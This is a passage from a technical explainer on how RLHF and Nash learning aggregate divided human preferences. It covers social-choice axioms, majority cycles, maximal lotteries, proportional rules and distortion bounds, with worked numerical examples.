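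The guarantee covers every direction, including those between options nobody has compared. If there is at least one unanimous direction, a standard result on linear inequalities implies that any θ respecting all such directions must be a nonnegative weighted sum of users' weight vectors. Pareto optimality therefore makes the reward a weighted sum of users' utilities but doesn't determine how much each user should count.

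The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference vector before computing the loss. Making the directions uniform is harder, may require reweighting the data or collecting more, and is not enough if lengths vary. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons a developer would need in practice. They also prove that pairwise majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data.

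### A linear version of Copeland's rule

Ge and colleagues look for a rule that meets both axioms by design. They first penalize the reward only when it disagrees with the majority on a pair. This gives pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and they prove that every linear rule based only on majority verdicts also fails Pareto optimality. Majorities can form a ranking that no linear reward produces. The rule must then reverse at least one majority, and because majority verdicts don't distinguish 51% from unanimity, it may reverse a preference that everyone shares.

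Their solution modifies Copeland's rule and works in four steps:

1. Count each option's majority wins.
2. List every pair on which all users agree, and require the final ranking to respect those pairs.
3. Give first place to the option with the most wins among those that some linear reward can rank first under these requirements.
4. Fix that choice, fill the next place in the same way, and continue to the end.

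An option can take a given place if a linear program finds a θ with θ · φ(x) ≥ θ · φ(y) + 1 whenever x has to rank above y. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of options. A feasible ranking that respects every unanimous preference always exists, because each user's own ranking is one.

The rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. It also ranks an option first if most users do, and keeps a winner first when a user moves it up in their ranking. But it violates separability, which requires that if a rule produces the same ranking for two separate groups, it also produces that ranking for the groups combined. Ge and colleagues show that a linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements with users, satisfies separability but not Pareto optimality.

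The modified Copeland rule is not yet a practical training method. It depends on which preferences are unanimous, but a developer can only estimate this from a few comparisons per user. A single dissenter or mistaken answer removes a unanimity requirement. The rule also produces a ranking, whereas RLHF needs scores. In the example with near-copies, θ = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 3) both give the ranking that the rule selects. But they rank a new option at (3, 0) differently relative to b, and doubling either one would change the trained policy without changing the ranking. Ge and colleagues offer the model as a way to compare methods and don't claim to outperform existing methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that also accepts partial preferences and majority cycles. The paper reports fewer violations of both axioms than with a linear Bradley–Terry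 fit on synthetic and real data, but the algorithm does not eliminate them.

### One label for each comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They note that usually at most one person labels each comparison, so its recorded win rate is either 0 or 1. They prove that in this case RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. A Condorcet winner ranks first because it has won every one of its comparisons in such data, so raising its score always lowers the loss.

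The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the labels and the reward model. The table shows what happens when the developer compares every pair equally often and users have consistent rankings.

| Reward model | Fitted to all users' choices | Fitted to majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Any score for each option | Pareto holds, majority consistency can fail | Both hold |
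| Linear in fixed features | Both can fail | Majority consistency holds, Pareto can fail |

Reducing the labels for each pair to one verdict gives majority consistency with either kind of reward model. Collecting only one label per pair has the same effect, but each verdict is then one person's judgment, and a different person may label each pair. The axioms then hold for the recorded labels but not necessarily for the population.

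In the 60/40 example, A is the population's Condorcet winner. If a user independently chosen at random labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. RLHF would follow the labels correctly in the first two cases, but it would rank A first less often than B.

When each pair of options has only one label, the learned ranking can reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose half of the users rank four options x, y, v, w and the other half rank them v, w, x, y, so everyone prefers x to y. If users from the first half label the comparisons of y with v and w, and users from the second half label the comparisons of x with v and w, then y has two wins and x has one, and a pooled fit scores y above x. When labelers are chosen at random, this happens with probability 1/16.

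Generalization weakens the result further. A reward model has to treat similar prompts alike to be useful on new ones. Single labels from different people on similar prompts then combine into win rates between 0 and 1, so the model is again fitting a divided population. Xiao and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation of RLHF's practical success. It shows that the method can follow a set of labels faithfully, but those labels may represent the users badly. Developers who want a reward model to follow the population's majority need several labels per pair.

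### How likely majority cycles are

If majority preferences form a cycle, no reward can agree with the majority on every pair of responses. Liu and colleagues prove that, with at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − e^(−poly(n)), where n is the number of responses to a prompt and poly(n) is a positive polynomial in n. The probability therefore tends to one as n grows. The theorem already holds for three labellers, although Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, describe it as a result about a growing pool of labellers.

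A simpler calculation shows why a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Suppose three labellers rank the responses independently and every order is equally likely. For any three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least about 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher because these figures leave out cycles among responses from different groups.

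Social choice theorists traditionally assume independent, random rankings, but this assumption poorly describes how people rank language-model responses. Most people prefer correct answers to wrong ones and clear answers to muddled ones, and such shared standards make majority cycles rarer. Cycles are impossible if, for example, an odd number of users each have an ideal summary length and like summaries less the further they are from it.

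A cycle may also matter little. If rankings are random and 10,000 people label every pair, chance moves a typical win rate only about half a percentage point away from 50%, so cycles consist of near-ties. A cycle among the worst responses won't affect the policy much. Having no Condorcet winner is more serious, and Liu and colleagues show that this also becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, though far more slowly than a cycle does. With three labellers, the probability of a winner falls roughly as 1/√n for n responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely.

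### Reproducing win rates as well as majorities

A reward can rank every pair as the majority does and still predict the wrong win rates. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and x beats z, each by 60 to 40. A reward that scores x highest and z lowest agrees with all three majorities. But a Bradley–Terry model that gives x 60% against y and y 60% against z must give x 69% against z. In general, Bradley–Terry scores can match all three win rates only if the log-odds of x over y, y over z and z over x add up to zero.

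Dong and colleagues measure such failures, and connect them to how finely the reward model distinguishes responses. They write p for the true win rate of a pair and q for the average win rate among all pairs with the same features. If r is the reward, its loss exceeds the lowest loss any predictor could achieve by

average of D_KL(p ‖ q) + average of D_KL(q ‖ σ(r(x) − r(y))).

The first part is the embedding loss, the information lost because the features represent different responses identically. The second is the agreement cost, which arises when no single score can reproduce the win rates that remain after this loss.

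In the example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. If the features distinguish all three, the best reward scores them equally and the agreement cost is 0.038. If the features merge two of the responses, their opposite results against the third average to 50%, so the agreement cost is zero but the embedding loss is 0.038. Finer features here turn embedding loss into agreement cost without changing the total.

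Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for the two parts that move in opposite directions as features become finer, and conclude that the richest representation can be worse than an intermediate one. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, they often found the lowest total at an intermediate number of features. But finer features can't raise the lowest achievable loss if the final layer can leave them unused, so any increase must come from something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or the limits that their theorem places on scores. The decomposition is exact, and it is useful because it separates a weakness that better features could fix from a disagreement that no score can represent, but it does not support hiding disagreement from the model to serve users better.

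### Whether a violated axiom harms anyone

Violations of Pareto optimality are the most concerning, since nobody gains when a system reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy apply the axiom to principles instead of people, treating helpfulness and harmlessness as voters. A reward that violates it can then rank a less helpful and more harmful answer above a better one. They consider the axiom more relevant in this setting because a few principles agree more often than many raters do.

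The harm can also be much larger than in the example with near-copies, where everyone lost only 0.02 by getting c instead of c′. A linear reward makes the same mistake for any two options that differ in the same direction, however large the difference. Suppose the trained system later chooses between two new options whose difference is (−1, 2). Both groups gain 1 from the better option, as much as either group gains or loses between a and b. But the learned reward scores the better option 0.15 lower than the worse one, and with a neutral reference policy and λ = 0.1, the system picks the worse option 82% of the time.

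However, the violation depends on such comparisons being missing from the data. In the example, it disappears if c′ moves to slightly more than twice its original distance from c, because the unanimous votes then have enough effect on the fit. The theorems establish that violations can occur, but don't measure how often they do in large reward models, whose features are themselves learned. Halpern and colleagues also point out that a reward that meets an axiom doesn't guarantee a policy that does, because the resulting policy also depends on the reference policy.

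Pairwise majority consistency is harder to defend as a general requirement. Hollender and Kraiczy consider two groups with different directions of preference and uniform data. The axiom requires the reward to follow the first group completely when it makes up 51% of the population and the second group completely when the first falls to 49%, whereas many developers would prefer a gradual compromise. In the two-route navigation example, following the majority means choosing the motorway, which gives drivers less average utility than the back roads. The best argument for the axiom is procedural. When nobody can compare one user's gains with another's losses, majority voting treats users equally, and the developer's choice of other options cannot overturn a majority. The axiom suits a decision that needs a clear mandate better than one where a minority has much more to lose.

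Ranking axioms may also be too narrow for a system that produces a distribution of answers. Xiao and colleagues propose three requirements for that distribution. They find that RLHF meets the two that preserve preference ratios where possible, but fails the one on fairness between groups.

Axioms are useful for testing learned rewards even where theorists disagree about whether rewards should satisfy them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, recommend them as a vocabulary for auditing learned systems. To test for Pareto optimality, a developer could take held-out pairs on which all annotators agreed and count how often the reward model scores the other answer higher. Some of these cases may not be true violations, because a few annotators can agree when users as a whole do not. If 80% of users prefer one answer, four annotators drawn at random from those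 users will all choose it 41% of the time.

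## Training a policy that no rival beats on average

When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking of the options contradicts at least one majority. A developer can avoid this by comparing whole policies instead of giving each option a single score.

### A game between two policies

Imagine two players who each choose a policy for the same situation. Each policy produces one option, and a randomly chosen user picks between the two. The first player's payoff is the win rate minus the loss rate,

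V(π, π′) = Σ_x Σ_y π(x) π′(y) M(x, y), where M(x, y) = p(x≻y) − p(y≻x),

and the second player's payoff is −V(π, π′). M(x, y) is the majority margin, so a 55–45 split gives a margin of 0.10. The developer wants a policy π with V(π, π′) ≥ 0 for every rival π′. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

With finitely many options, there is always a policy that no rival beats on average. Let v be the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the second player can hold the first to v and so guarantee −v. The game is symmetric, so both players can guarantee the same amount. Hence v = −v, so v is zero, and a policy that guarantees v never loses on average. This holds even when the majorities form a cycle.

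Suppose three groups of drivers always pick the route they rank higher.

| Share | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Motorway | Ring road | Back roads |
| 35% | Ring road | Back roads | Motorway |
| 25% | Back roads | Motorway | Ring road |

The motorway beats the ring road by 65 to 35, the ring road beats the back roads by 75 to 25, and the back roads beat the motorway by 60 to 40. The margins are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Let m, r and b be the equilibrium probabilities of the three routes. A rival that always proposes the same route must break even:

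- motorway: 0.20b − 0.30r = 0
- ring road: 0.30m − 0.50b = 0
- back roads: 0.50r − 0.20m = 0

The solution is m = 0.5, r = 0.2 and b = 0.3. In any three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

The ring road has the highest Borda score because it beats the back roads by a wide margin, so a fit to the pooled comparisons would rank it first if all pairs were equally common. However, the equilibrium policy proposes the ring road least often, because that route loses to the motorway.

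### From maximal lotteries to Nash learning

Voting theorists call an equilibrium policy of this game a maximal lottery, and it is also known as the von Neumann winner. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn, who proposed it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to language models. In its method, NLHF, the developer fits a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first, and then trains the policy toward the equilibrium. The payoff is the win rate alone, which equals (1 + V)/2, so the equilibrium is the same. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that NLHF without a KL penalty produces a maximal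 lottery.

A preference model also depends less on which pairs the developer collects. With enough data and a flexible model, the predicted win rate of x against y is the same however often the pair appears. In the earlier example, where A beat both rivals by 60 to 40, a pooled fit chose A or B depending on how often C appeared, while the maximal lottery always chooses A. But the win rates still depend on who supplies the labels, and with limited data the model will be less accurate on rare pairs.

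### Adding the penalty

As in RLHF, developers usually keep the policy close to a reference policy. If P(π≻π′) is the win rate between two policies, the regularized payoff is

P(π≻π′) − λ D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ D_KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The penalty makes the equilibrium unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the reason: the payoff is now strictly concave in the first player's policy and strictly convex in the second's. The equilibrium satisfies

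π(x) = π_ref(x) · e^(P(x≻π)/λ) / Z.

This has the same form as the RLHF solution, but the score is now the option's win rate against the policy's own output. It changes as the policy changes, so training has to find both together. With a neutral reference policy, the routes get these probabilities:

| λ | Motorway | Ring road | Back roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 24% |
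| 0.01 | 51% | 21% | 28% |
| No penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% |

### One training algorithm

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, starts from a policy π₀ and repeats three steps for t = 0, 1, 2, …, with step size η = 2/(λ(t + 2)).

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy to form an opponent, ν(x) ∝ π_t(x)^(1−ηλ) · π_ref(x)^(ηλ).
2. Find each option's win rate against this opponent, P(x≻ν).
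3. Set the next policy to π_(t+1)(x) ∝ ν(x) · e^(ηP(x≻ν)).

In the first round ηλ = 1, so the opponent is the reference policy. For the routes with λ = 0.1, this round gives the ring road 44%, because that road wins most often against a uniform choice. In later rounds the opponent is closer to the current policy, and the motorway overtakes the ring road.

If π* is the regularized equilibrium, each round satisfies

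D_KL(π* ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ηλ) D_KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term shrinks the divergence between the policy and the equilibrium, and the second is the error from taking a finite step. With the step sizes above, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)). To guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01, the algorithm needs about 800 rounds at λ = 1 and 80,000 at λ = 0.1.

The guarantee applies to the latest policy, whereas in older methods such as fictitious play, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of space. But the proof assumes that the algorithm can set each option's probability separately and knows the win rates exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts this approach with work by Ye and colleagues, who also learn the preference model from a finite set of candidates.

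For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with gradient steps on sampled answers. They tested this on a summarization task, with another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. A policy trained against a mix of the current policy and the reference policy, with one-eighth weight on the reference, beat an RLHF policy in 59.8% of comparisons. The win rate was 48.9% after training against the current policy alone and 14.8% after training against the reference policy alone. They caution that the comparison doesn't establish that NLHF is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models. The test also doesn't measure how either method handles disagreement between users, because a single language model was the judge.

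### What the equilibrium guarantees

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. The lottery gives no probability to an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative. It is also independent of clones, so adding a copy of one option leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged.

Brandl and colleagues prove that, under mild regularity conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with two properties:

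- If two separate electorates would choose the same lottery, the combined electorate chooses it too.
- If voters treat several options as variants of one, the rule divides that one option's probability between the variants as it would in a vote between them alone.

Borda's rule has the first property but not the second.

Under maximal lotteries, an option can lose probability when voters rank it higher, a flaw that Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Suppose a fifth of the 25% group ranked the back roads first, the ring road second and the motorway third. The policy would propose the ring road 22% of the time. If those drivers moved the ring road to first place, its share would fall to 20%, because its larger margin over the back roads would raise the motorway's share.

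### What survives the penalty and approximation

With a penalty, a Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability and may not even get the largest share. In the 60/40 example, A's win rate against the policy exceeds B's by 0.1 − 0.5π(C). The pooled fit gave the same formula, but with C's share of the comparisons in place of π(C), its share of the policy's output. With a neutral reference policy, A gets the largest share if λ is below about 0.43. At λ = 0.1, the policy chooses A 64% of the time, B 31% and C 5%.

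Exact clones remain harmless if the reference policy divides the original option's probability between them. They have the same win rate against the policy, so the penalty formula multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. But if adding another wording raises the answer's total probability under the reference policy, the trained policy also gives that answer more probability.

Near-copies are more dangerous because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, they can change a maximal lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose x beats y by 51 to 49, so x gets all the probability. A reworded version x′ loses to y by 49 to 51, but 60% of users prefer x′ to x. The three options now form a cycle, and y's probability rises from 0 to 83%. The penalty makes the result more stable by keeping the policy close to the reference. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives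 y half the probability and splits the rest evenly between the two wordings, y's probability rises only from 48% to 51%.

Estimation error weakens the guarantee gradually. Suppose the best rival beats the learned policy by an average margin of at most ε, and a Condorcet winner beats every other option by at least γ. A rival that always chose the winner would beat the policy by at least γ times the policy's probability of choosing another option. The policy must therefore choose the winner with probability at least 1 − ε/γ. When ε is 0.02, this lower bound is 90% if γ is 0.20, but zero if γ is 0.02.

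*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that vary by user group, and its bound also covers a single group. For ten options and no KL limit, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence after about 470,000 comparisons if one option in each pair comes from the current policy. With uniformly drawn pairs, the figure is about 2.4 million. Far fewer comparisons may be enough in either case.

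### Random answers and extra computation

One objection to a randomized policy is that it can give two people different answers to the same question, or one person different answers on different days. Brandl and colleagues reply that maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no clear winner. They cite simulations with up to 30 options in which the lottery randomized among fewer than four on average. They also argue that lotteries suit frequent, low-stakes choices, such as the next song on an internet radio station, better than a single important decision. Language models usually sample their answers anyway. The objection is stronger for medical advice, where a patient may get only one answer, so a bad draw won't average out.

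NLHF also takes more work than fitting a score. For 100 options, a reward model needs 100 scores, while a preference model has to predict 4,950 win rates. Linear programming finds the maximal lottery efficiently once those win rates are known, but a prompt has too many possible answers to list, so training must generate answers from an opponent as well as from the current policy. This extra work is hard to justify when a single score already predicts the win rates well. NLHF makes more sense when direct comparisons reveal cycles or when the pooled fit contradicts clear majorities. It also has the best possible worst-case bound on lost average utility, as the next section explains.

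### When 51% of users decide everything

With two options, the maximal lottery always chooses the one that a majority of users prefer, even if the majority is only 51%. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count majority rule as an advantage and criticize RLHF for violating it. But the lottery then never chooses the option that the other 49% prefer, and the outcome switches when an option's support crosses 50%, as it does under pairwise majority consistency.

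Munos and colleagues show that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the population in a three-option cycle, but this does not hold with two options. Penalizing departures from a reference policy makes the result less extreme. With a neutral reference, the 51% option gets 73% of the probability at λ = 0.01 and 52% at λ = 0.1. However, the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference, which need not reflect what users want. If the reference gives the majority's option a 10% probability, λ = 0.1 raises that to just 11%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) instead judges a lottery by its worst result across groups, which requires separate win rates for each group.

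Kim and colleagues instead want each option's probability to reflect the share of users who rank it first. They call that share w and propose two axioms:

- Population-proportional alignment: each option's probability is at least αw, where α is positive and may depend on the population.
- Population-bounded manipulability: if an option's supporters misreport their rankings, its probability is at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. They can therefore make their option certain only if they are the whole population.

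Choosing a random user's favourite satisfies both axioms perfectly. But, as the discussion of the Borda score showed, we can't work out from win rates how many users rank each option first.

### Estimating proportional shares

Win rates do give an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an option first picks it in every comparison, so w can't exceed the option's lowest win rate, u. Kim and colleagues' rule gives each option i the probability

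π(i) = u_i / Σ_j u_j.

For the three routes, the lowest win rates are 40%, 35% and 25%. These sum to one, so the policy picks each route with probability equal to the share of drivers who rank it first. If a beats both b and c, and b beats c, each by two to one, the lowest win rates are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Since u_i is at least w_i, each option's probability is at least its first-choice share w_i multiplied by 1/Σu_j. A developer can calculate that factor from the win rates alone. For a, b and c, it is three quarters, whatever the first-choice shares are. The rule also satisfies Pareto optimality, and an option never loses probability by rising in voters' rankings. If a share w of users favour an option, misreporting can't raise its probability above (1 + w)/2, so a quarter of users can't push their favourite above 62.5%.

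The guarantee can be weak when there are many options. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no rule based on win rates can guarantee more than 2/M of the first-choice share for every population. If every pair splits evenly, half of the users might rank one option first and the other half rank it last, but the win rates would not distinguish it from the others. Their rule achieves this limit because two options' win rates against each other sum to one, so u_i + u_j ≤ 1 for every pair and the u values sum to at most M/2.

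A policy can't both be proportional and always choose a Condorcet winner. If users split 51–49 between two options, a proportional policy chooses the majority's option 51% of the time, but a policy that always chooses the Condorcet winner chooses it every time. Kim and colleagues therefore also offer a compromise that makes π(i) proportional to u_i · e^(κu_i). At κ = 0 this is the original rule, and as κ grows the policy concentrates on the option with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

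The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table shows the win rate against a uniform policy for films and against the original model for the other tasks. Its last column gives the smallest ratio of an option's probability to its first-choice share.

| Task | Method | Win rate | Smallest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |
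| | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| | NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional rule | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional rule | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional rule | 84.0% | 0.50 |
| | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

In the film results, the policy often proposes films that most people like less, which is a clear drawback of proportionality. The language-model results are less convincing. With ten colours, the exact rule guarantees a ratio of at least 0.2, but the trained model reached only 0.09, so the guarantee did not hold after training. For expertise and style, GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the answers, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge adds noise.

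The rule also ignores everything below first place. If 5% of users favour an answer that everyone else finds offensive, they are still entitled to a share of the output. And the rule isn't independent of clones. If 60% of users prefer x to y, it gives x 60%. If x comes in two wordings that users like equally, each has a lowest win rate of 50%, so together they get 71%. With three wordings, they get 79%. If the list of options is short, a developer can avoid the clone problem by asking users for their favourite and copying the answers of randomly chosen users.

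## How much average utility is lost

The motorway won 54% of drivers' comparisons with the back roads, although the back roads gave drivers more benefit on average. Distortion measures how bad this kind of loss can get. For a given population, take the ratio

(highest average utility of any permitted policy) / (average utility of the learned policy).

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take across all populations, given unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy. With a distortion of 2, users could get half the average utility that the best policy would give them. For the motorway and the back roads, the ratio is 0.64/0.54, or about 1.19.

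### Why inconsistent choices help

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to judge voting rules. Their voters rank options consistently, so a ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is. Suppose 51% of users value option a at 0.01 and b at 0, while the other 49% value b at 1 and a at 0. Option a wins the vote 51 to 49, but b has about 96 times its average utility. We can make this ratio as large as we like by replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number.

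Theorists usually exclude such cases by putting every voter's utilities on a common scale, for example by making them sum to one. Gölz and colleagues recall that even then, the distortion of every deterministic rule grows at least in proportion to m², where m is the number of options, and that of every randomized rule at least in proportion to √m. Borda's rule and all rules that always elect a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Plurality, which counts only first choices, is the best deterministic rule by this measure, but few social choice theorists defend it.

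Many researchers have therefore assumed that voters and options are points in a space and that voters prefer nearby options. Several natural rules then have a distortion that doesn't grow with the number of options. But the assumption restricts tastes a good deal, because if one user likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must also like y.

Bradley–Terry choices offer another way to avoid this loss, because users with a weak preference answer almost at random. In the example with a and b, if β = 5, the 51% who prefer a pick it only 51% of the time, while the 49% who prefer b pick it more than 99% of the time. Option a therefore wins just 26% of comparisons, and b, the better option, has the higher win rate.

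If choice probabilities increased linearly with utility, there would be no loss. Caragiannis and Procaccia showed this in 2011 for users who each vote for one option with a probability equal to its utility, so that an option's share of the votes estimates its average utility. But the sigmoid is curved, and that curvature causes the unavoidable loss in the results below.

### Two straight lines around the sigmoid

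Gölz and colleagues require utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and they give all users the same β. Write U(x) for the average utility of option x, and let

k = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

This is the slope of the straight line that joins the sigmoid's midpoint to its value at β, the largest possible argument. The sigmoid's slope at the midpoint itself is ¼, which is steeper. The linearization lemma puts every win rate between two expressions that depend only on average utilities:

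β(k·U(x) − ¼U(y)) ≤ p(x≻y) − ½ ≤ β(¼U(x) − k·U(y)).

The proof of the upper bound first considers a single user and the difference between that user's probability of picking x and one half. If the user likes x at least as much as y, the relevant part of the sigmoid lies below its tangent at the midpoint, so the difference is at most (β/4)(u(x) − u(y)). If the user likes x less than y, the curve lies below the joining line, so the difference is at most βk(u(x) − u(y)). Because utilities are never negative and k is at most ¼, both limits are at most β(¼u(x) − k·u(y)). Averaging over users gives the upper bound, and exchanging x and y gives the lower bound.

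The bounds are wide. For the drivers, with β = 4, they only show that the motorway's win rate against the back roads is between 12% and 73%. But they hold for every population with those two average utilities, no matter how its members disagree.

### The guarantee for NLHF

The lemma leads to a short proof for Nash learning. Let π be the NLHF policy and π* the permitted policy with the highest average utility. By construction, no permitted rival beats π on average, so π wins at least half of its comparisons with π*. Applying the upper bound to options drawn from the two policies gives

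0 ≤ β(¼U(π) − k·U(π*)).

Rearranging, U(π*)/U(π) is at most 1/(4k), which equals

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The proof holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any choice of pairs for the developer to compare, provided that every pair appears sometimes. The KL limit matters only because it makes the set of permitted policies closed and convex, which ensures that an equilibrium exists. Other measures of distance from the reference policy would also work if they define such a set.

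| β | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(β) | 1.08 | 1.31 | 2.53 | 5.00 |

For large β, D(β) is close to β/2. It falls toward 1 as users become less consistent, because small values of β keep choices on the nearly straight part of the sigmoid. However, less consistent choices also require more data. With n users, the bound on average utility includes a statistical error that is proportional to 1/β and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The error also grows when some options rarely appear. If each user gives one comparison and the developer draws the rarest option half as often, the bound requires about four times as many users for the same accuracy.

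As an example, Gölz and colleagues suppose that a user picks the worst possible option over the best one 1% of the time. That corresponds to β = log 99, or about 4.6, and a distortion of 2.34, so NLHF guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. If the user made this mistake only 0.1% of the time, the distortion would be 3.46.

The guarantee also holds for training with a penalty λ, but only relative to policies that are no further from the reference policy than the trained one. This makes it weak when λ is large, because the trained policy then stays close to the reference policy and is compared only with others that are at least as close. A method that returned the reference policy unchanged would look perfect. Gölz and colleagues therefore fix the limit on distance from the reference policy in advance when they define distortion.

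### A loss that no method can avoid

NLHF's guarantee is the best possible when each user answers once. The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a coin flip, although one option is much better than the rest. For β = 5, it can look like this:

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of every other option |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 90.8% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.092 | 0.036 |

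The minority picks option a over any other option 99.3% of the time, and the majority does so 45.0% of the time, which averages to 50% across all users. All users are indifferent between the remaining options, so those comparisons also split evenly. Yet option a has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others.

The factor comes from the sigmoid's shape. The majority's utility gap of 0.04 moves its choice probability 0.050 away from one half, or 1.25 per unit of utility. The minority's gap of 1 moves its choice probability by 0.493. A unit of utility in the majority therefore has about 2.5 times as much influence on the win rates as a unit in the minority. The two groups' effects on the win rates balance in this population because the minority has 2.5 times as much utility in total.

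Since every pair splits evenly, swapping a with any other option produces the same data. The data therefore don't identify which option is a, and for at least one labelling, any method chooses the best option with probability at most 1/m. The resulting loss is a factor of at least 2.19 with ten options and 2.49 with a hundred. As the number of options grows and the majority's utilities shrink, the factor approaches D(5) = 2.53. These factors measure the loss from missing information described in the section on mixed populations.

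The argument is weaker when each user gives several answers that can be linked to that user. Suppose each user compares a with two other options and answers independently. Both answers favour a in 27.5% of cases, compared with 25% for any other option in the same position, because the minority chooses a almost every time. With enough users, a developer could use this difference to identify a.

For two or more comparisons per user, Gölz and colleagues therefore limit the lower bound to methods that give a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m. A Condorcet loser is an option that loses to each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both meet this condition. If we raise the majority's utilities slightly, a narrowly loses every pairwise vote, so such a method can't give it a probability above 1/m even after identifying it.

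They say that a rule that used these correlations to pick *a* would arguably be unnatural. That view is reasonable if majority verdicts matter in themselves. But for a developer whose stated aim is average utility, *a* would be the right choice, and the Condorcet condition prevents it. Linked answers can reduce the loss only if the developer is willing to overrule narrow majorities.

### The pooled fit without a KL limit

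When nothing holds the policy near its reference, RLHF and DPO put all the probability on the option with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is then at most D(β)², which is 6.42 at β = 5. The square appears because the proof uses the lemma twice.

Let b be the Borda winner, x* the option with the highest average utility, and U(μ) the average utility of the options drawn for comparison. Since b's Borda score is at least that of x*, the lemma gives

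¼U(b) + (¼ − k)U(μ) ≥ k·U(x*).

Borda scores average one half, so the winner's score is at least one half, and the lemma then gives U(μ) ≤ U(b)/(4k). Substituting this bound into the inequality gives U(x*)/U(b) ≤ 1/(4k)², which is D(β)².

Borda's true worst case may be lower than that, but it is higher than NLHF's. Gölz and colleagues' lower bound is about 3.48 at β = 5 and approaches β as choices become sharper, while NLHF's distortion approaches β/2. The following population comes close to the bound.

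| Share of users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.1% | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 83.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.0416 |
| Average | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.038 |

Options a and b tie, c beats b in 50.2% of comparisons, and a beats c in 53.3%. If b makes up 96% of the options drawn, and a and c make up 2% each, an option's Borda score depends almost entirely on how it does against b. Option c therefore ranks first, even though a has 3.3 times c's average utility. A maximal lottery never chooses c, because c loses to a.

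This failure also requires an extremely weak penalty. The fitted scores of c and a differ by only about 0.001, so even at λ = 0.01 the trained policy would raise c's odds relative to a by just 12%. The lower bound shows what can happen in principle, not what a developer should typically expect.

The same bounds apply to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where average utility is how useful a language model is for a randomly chosen user and task. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model on the list.

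### How a KL limit can make RLHF far worse

With a KL limit, the policy can't simply move to the highest-scoring option. It may have to choose between options that the reward model misranks because its scores were fitted mainly to comparisons with other options. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's loss of average utility can then grow exponentially with β.

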